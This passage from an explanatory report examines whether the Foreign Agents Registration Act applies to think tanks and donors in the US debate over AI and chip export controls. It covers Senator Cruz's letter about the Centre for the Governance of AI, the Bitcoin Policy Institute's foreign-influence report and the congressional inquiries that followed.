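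Cruz's complaint about the records was much better supported. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found in 2022 that the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data and therefore did "not know how often the program is being used". Axios' *Scoop* reported that the auditor also saw advantages in the programme. Anyone who wants to know which outside institutions supply staff to BIS must ask the agency, and may have to file a records request and wait.

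None of the four agencies appears to have published an answer. Axios said the letters could lead to a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, with the power to seek subpoenas. No findings seem to have followed, and his office did not respond when the Examiner asked about the subject in 2026.

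## Whether foreign-agent law applies

Senator Cruz also suspected foreign influence on American AI policy, and in November 2024 he asked the Justice Department to investigate a British research centre under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This 1938 law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the department and disclose that work. In 2026 Republican committee leaders raised similar suspicions about other groups.

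FARA does not cover grants from Moskovitz and Tuna, who are American citizens living in the United States and give through American organisations. It could cover work for a foreign donor, such as Jaan Tallinn, or for a research centre based abroad.

### How the test works

A person normally has to register if they act for a foreign principal, at its request or under its direction or control, and the work includes political activity in the United States.

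A foreign principal can be a government, an organisation or an individual. Companies, charities and other bodies count if they are organised under foreign law or have their main place of business abroad. Anyone outside the United States also counts, except an American citizen whose permanent home is in the United States. A private philanthropist in Estonia is therefore a foreign principal, and an American who has settled in Shanghai can be one too.

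The link between the principal and the person acting for it is harder to judge, because the statute includes anyone who acts at the principal's "request". ICNL's *FARA Comment to Justice Department* (2025) points out that, read literally, the word would cover someone who arranged a talk in Pittsburgh for a visiting activist from Myanmar. A federal appeals court has read it more narrowly, as "somewhere between a command and a plea". The Justice Department's May 2020 guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, adds that the principal must have some power over the agent, or the agent must feel some obligation to comply. Officials consider how specific the request was, whether the principal paid, whether the person had their own reasons to do the work, and how closely the two stayed in touch.

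Under the same guidance, a person does not become an agent merely by expressing views that suit a foreign country. Sharing a client's views is not a defence for someone who does act as an agent, since lobbyists often agree with their clients.

Political activity is the easiest part to prove. It includes anything a person does that they expect or intend to influence American officials, or any section of the public, on domestic or foreign policy. A published report on chip controls and a briefing for a career official at BIS both qualify, although neither is a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). FARA has no equivalent of the LDA's 20 per cent threshold. The law firm Covington warns in *FARA* (2026) that a literal reading of the law could require think tanks and universities to register.

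The case against Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at think tanks, shows what prosecutors mean by direction. They indicted her in July 2024, alleging that she acted under a South Korean intelligence officer's control when she promoted policy positions in articles and interviews. Terry asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026).

### Exemptions

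Many think tanks rely on an exemption for people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific work. Inside Political Law explains that the exemption does not cover anyone who also engages in political activity for the foreign principal. In January 2022 the Justice Department told a vice president of a foreign university to register because the job included managing relations with the US government, even though the university received no money from its own government. The exemption is much more likely to cover a foreign-funded study of how chips are made than a foreign-funded campaign for a chip rule.

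Someone who works for a foreign company, charity or individual can register under the LDA instead of FARA. Congress created this option in 1995 to focus FARA on agents of governments and political parties, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions*. In July 2025 the department told a foreign nonprofit advocating US sanctions that a valid LDA registration would exempt it from FARA, as long as no foreign government or party was the main beneficiary of its work. The nonprofit even received some money from foreign governments, ICNL notes. But a group can't use this exemption if its staff spend too little time lobbying to register under the LDA.

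Another exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Lawyers call it the commercial exemption, but nonprofits use it too, and whether they can accept a foreign grant without registering often depends on it.

### When foreign money leads to registration

In March 2024 the Justice Department told an American nonprofit that it did not have to register as a foreign agent for accepting a grant from a foreign nonprofit. The grant supported the recipient's existing aims, the donor had no significant influence over the work, and no foreign government directed it. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law includes the opinion in its list *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*.

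The department has been much stricter about money from foreign governments. In October 2021 it told a peace-building group to register over a foreign government grant that the group described as having "no strings attached". The grant agreement set objectives and required a final report, which the department considered enough to make the group an agent. Two years earlier it had advised a diaspora organisation to register because it received 30 to 50 per cent of its funding from a foreign government, even though that government did not direct or control it.

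Private foreign money can also lead to registration when the donor stays involved. In June 2024 the department refused an exemption to an American law firm that a foreign nonprofit was paying to sue companies. The nonprofit had helped find plaintiffs, planned to contribute expertise, could stop the funding and did not expect the public to learn of its role.

The Justice Department's advisory opinions are an unreliable guide. Each one answers a particular request, with identifying details removed. The department also posted seventeen new opinions in 2025 and then took them down, according to Covington's *DOJ Posts, Then Takes Down, Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025).

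The rules may also change. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule based on "many, but not all" of its January 2025 proposals. PolicyRisk's *DOJ Updates Rules for Tracking Foreign Government Lobbyists* says one of those proposals would have officials weigh how much foreigners influence or finance a domestic nonprofit before granting the commercial exemption. If the final rule keeps this proposal, how much a think tank depends on a foreign donor would matter more in deciding whether it qualifies for the exemption.

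As attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told the Justice Department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement and guidance, according to Mondaq's *AG Bondi Issues Important FARA Directive*. The September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, however, later directed investigators to examine possible FARA violations by nonprofits and by Americans living abroad.

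### The Centre for the Governance of AI

In his letter of 21 November 2024, Cruz wrote that staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit based in Britain, had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI. The Centre was also due to hold a conference in San Francisco that week with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Cruz called the Centre's American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office and concluded that the Centre should register as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

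On Cruz's account, two parts of the test are easy to meet, because a British organisation is a foreign principal and lobbying Congress is political activity. Cruz was less clear about who the agent was. He described the Centre as a "principal of a foreign agent", which confuses the statute's terms. A foreign organisation that speaks for itself is the principal, and the possible agents are the people who act for it in the United States.

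That mistake does not defeat Cruz's case. In its July 2025 opinion, the Justice Department treated a foreign nonprofit's own staff as its agents. On that view, the Centre's employees would have needed an exemption to lobby in Washington, which they could have obtained through an LDA registration. Cruz did not mention an LDA registration when he announced the letter, and neither did the Centre when it replied.

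Cruz also quoted the statute in a shortened form that changes its meaning. His version appears to require an organisation to register if a foreign principal finances most of its activities. In the full text, that clause describes an intermediary, and the person who may have to register is someone acting for the intermediary. The department used similar reasoning in July 2019, when it told a public relations firm to register for its advocacy on behalf of American nonprofits funded by a foreign government.

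Cruz's most serious suggestion was that the Centre might be serving the British government. He pointed to the conference and to "research collaborations" with the AI Safety Institute, but cited no evidence that British officials had asked or instructed the Centre to influence American policy. A joint event can create a link covered by FARA, depending on its terms. Five weeks before Cruz wrote, the department told an American nonprofit to register for co-hosting a conference abroad with a foreign research institute, because it had agreed to pay for American policymakers to attend. Cruz described no comparable agreement for the San Francisco conference.

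The Centre told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). It did not explain why it thought it had no duty to register. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December. The Justice Department had not responded to FedScoop by publication.

### A foreign donor to an American think tank

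Jaan Tallinn is a foreign principal because he is an Estonian who lives abroad. In 2025 he supported RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which tries to inform American policy. But the money was for general support, and there is no public sign that he asked for a particular report or recommendation. RAND had also worked on AI policy before his gift, so the March 2024 opinion suggests that RAND would not have to register as a foreign agent.

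More specific terms could change the answer. If a philanthropist in London, rather than Open Philanthropy, had paid the Institute for Security and Technology under a written agreement to build support for stricter chip enforcement, the institute would have accepted a specific political task from a foreign principal. It would probably have needed an exemption.

The academic exemption would probably not help, and the LDA exemption would require the institute to register as a lobbying organisation. The institute would have to argue that enforcing American export law mainly serves an American interest. That argument is reasonable but might fail. In October 2024 the department told an American consultant to register for promoting wider sanctions on a country's fossil fuels on behalf of a foreign nonprofit. The department decided that the work served American interests only "incidentally" and also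 appeared to promote the interests of a foreign government.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

Most of the foreign-influence claims that reached Congress in 2026 drew on the work of one think tank, the Bitcoin Policy Institute. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which it published on 18 May 2026, described three sources of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and charities founded by foreign billionaires. The paper focused on opposition to data centres but also covered opposition to chip export controls.

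Donors who favour the controls, such as Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, are not among the three.

| Source of money or messages | Position on chip export controls | Evidence of foreign direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media | Against | Clear, because the state controls them |
| Groups that Singham funds | Against, in several publications | Alleged; Singham denies taking direction from the Chinese Communist Party |
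| Wyss and Oak foundations | None shown | Grants, but no instructions |
| Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn | Fund much research in favour | Not part of the institute's charge |

#### Who funds the institute

Citation Needed's *Bitcoin Policy Institute* lists the institute's own funding as undisclosed and notes that the institute has a 501(c)(4) lobbying arm. Other sources identify some supporters. *Swan Launches Fundraiser With Bitcoin Policy Institute* (Lubka, 2022) reports that Swan, a bitcoin company, announced in October 2022 that it was donating. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Bitcoin Policy Institute* records a 2022 grant from OpenSats, a charity that supports bitcoin software.

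Less than two weeks before it published its report on foreign influence, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced that Xapo Bank, headquartered in Gibraltar, had paid for a programme to educate British officials about bitcoin. The bank is a foreign principal under FARA's definition, but a programme aimed at British officials is not political activity in the United States, so the grant should not require registration.

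The institute says no funder directs or approves its conclusions, and RAND and CSET make similar statements. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, had been a speechwriter and adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Before that he was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company whose industry has an obvious interest in data centres.

#### Chinese state media

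The institute's examples from state media are easy to check because the outlets published them under their own names. A Chinese state broadcaster blamed data centres for higher American electricity prices in October 2025. Earlier that year it interviewed Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, who argued that chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate.

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that supported apparent covert influence operations on American AI policy. One group posed as Americans and criticised data centres. According to RedState, the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients, and OpenAI did not describe ordinary opposition to data centres as foreign-directed.

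#### Neville Roy Singham

Singham is an American who sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017 and moved his business operations to Shanghai. He had channelled about $278 million to six American nonprofits by 2023, according to a Fox News review that the institute cites. One recipient, the People's Forum in New York, has openly defended taking his money.

Another, the research institute Tricontinental, has criticised American chip restrictions since November 2021. In April 2023 it opened a newsletter with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's attack on the export controls. These publications show that the network opposes the controls. Nvidia also opposes strict controls, for commercial reasons, and agreeing with Beijing does not make either of them a foreign agent.

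Singham's groups are accused of acting for China. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that he worked closely with Chinese state media. Singham says he does not work at the Chinese Communist Party's direction, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Bitcoin Policy Institute overstates the evidence by describing his payments to an Indian outlet as "judicially identified" as Chinese government money. Its source is a police charge sheet, which contains accusations, not a court's findings.

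FARA might apply even without proof that Beijing directs Singham. If his permanent home is in Shanghai, he is a foreign principal himself, and the question is whether he directs the American groups he funds. Proof that Beijing directs him would rule out the LDA exemption and probably the commercial one.

A federal grand jury in New York has been investigating the husband of a Code Pink founder. The inquiry began with possible violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act and widened to whether he moved money unlawfully through nonprofits and lied on their tax returns, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*. Prosecutors had not charged him when the article was published in July 2026, and no charges appear to have followed.

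#### Foreign billionaires

The institute's third group is mainly the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which the British businessman Alan Parker founded. Its most direct example is the Wyss Foundation's 2024 grant of $1,255,000 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter calling for a national halt to new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt in Congress a few months later.

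The grant and the letter are documented, but the institute does not show that Wyss asked for the letter or that his money paid for work on data centres. It treats the 107 days between the letter and the bill as a sign of coordination. Advocacy groups routinely ask sympathetic members of Congress for bills, so the interval is little evidence that a donor was involved.

### The letters from Congress

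On 4 June, House Energy and Commerce Committee chairman Brett Guthrie and two subcommittee chairmen responded to the report by asking the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing by 18 June. They wrote that evidence "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI development, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) noted that the reports the chairmen cited did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns.

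Food & Water Watch, a leading opponent of data centres, called the claims "disingenuous attacks" and said energy bills, water use and pollution were driving the opposition. When asked whether China was funding the movement, President Trump said he was not worried about it.

In the request most relevant to chip policy, a letter of 21 July, Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues asked the Justice Department to examine whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. That wording would include groups on both sides of the chip debate, but the letter focuses on money tied to hostile governments, and its examples come from opponents of data centres.

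Rep. Lance Gooden has also proposed a bill that would make think tanks and nonprofits disclose significant gifts from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*. As he describes it, the bill would not cover gifts from private individuals such as Tallinn or Singham.

The September letter concerned tax law more than FARA. Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked Bessent and the IRS whether charities had served foreign interests and whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money. They had made a broader request about groups with Chinese ties in April, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). This time they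 cited a second Bitcoin Policy Institute report, by Bessent's former speechwriter, which linked a small socialist party to 21 local campaigns against data centres.

Smith's committee had already subpoenaed the People's Forum in July, seeking its contracts with foreign entities and its communications with Singham. The group's director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the inquiry "a witch hunt", and the group's lawyer called it an attack on political views the committee's leaders dislike (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). In October the People's Forum and BreakThrough News, another group in Singham's network, rejected the committee's demand for financial records. BreakThrough News said that forcing journalists to testify would amount to press intimidation, according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress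 diktat*.
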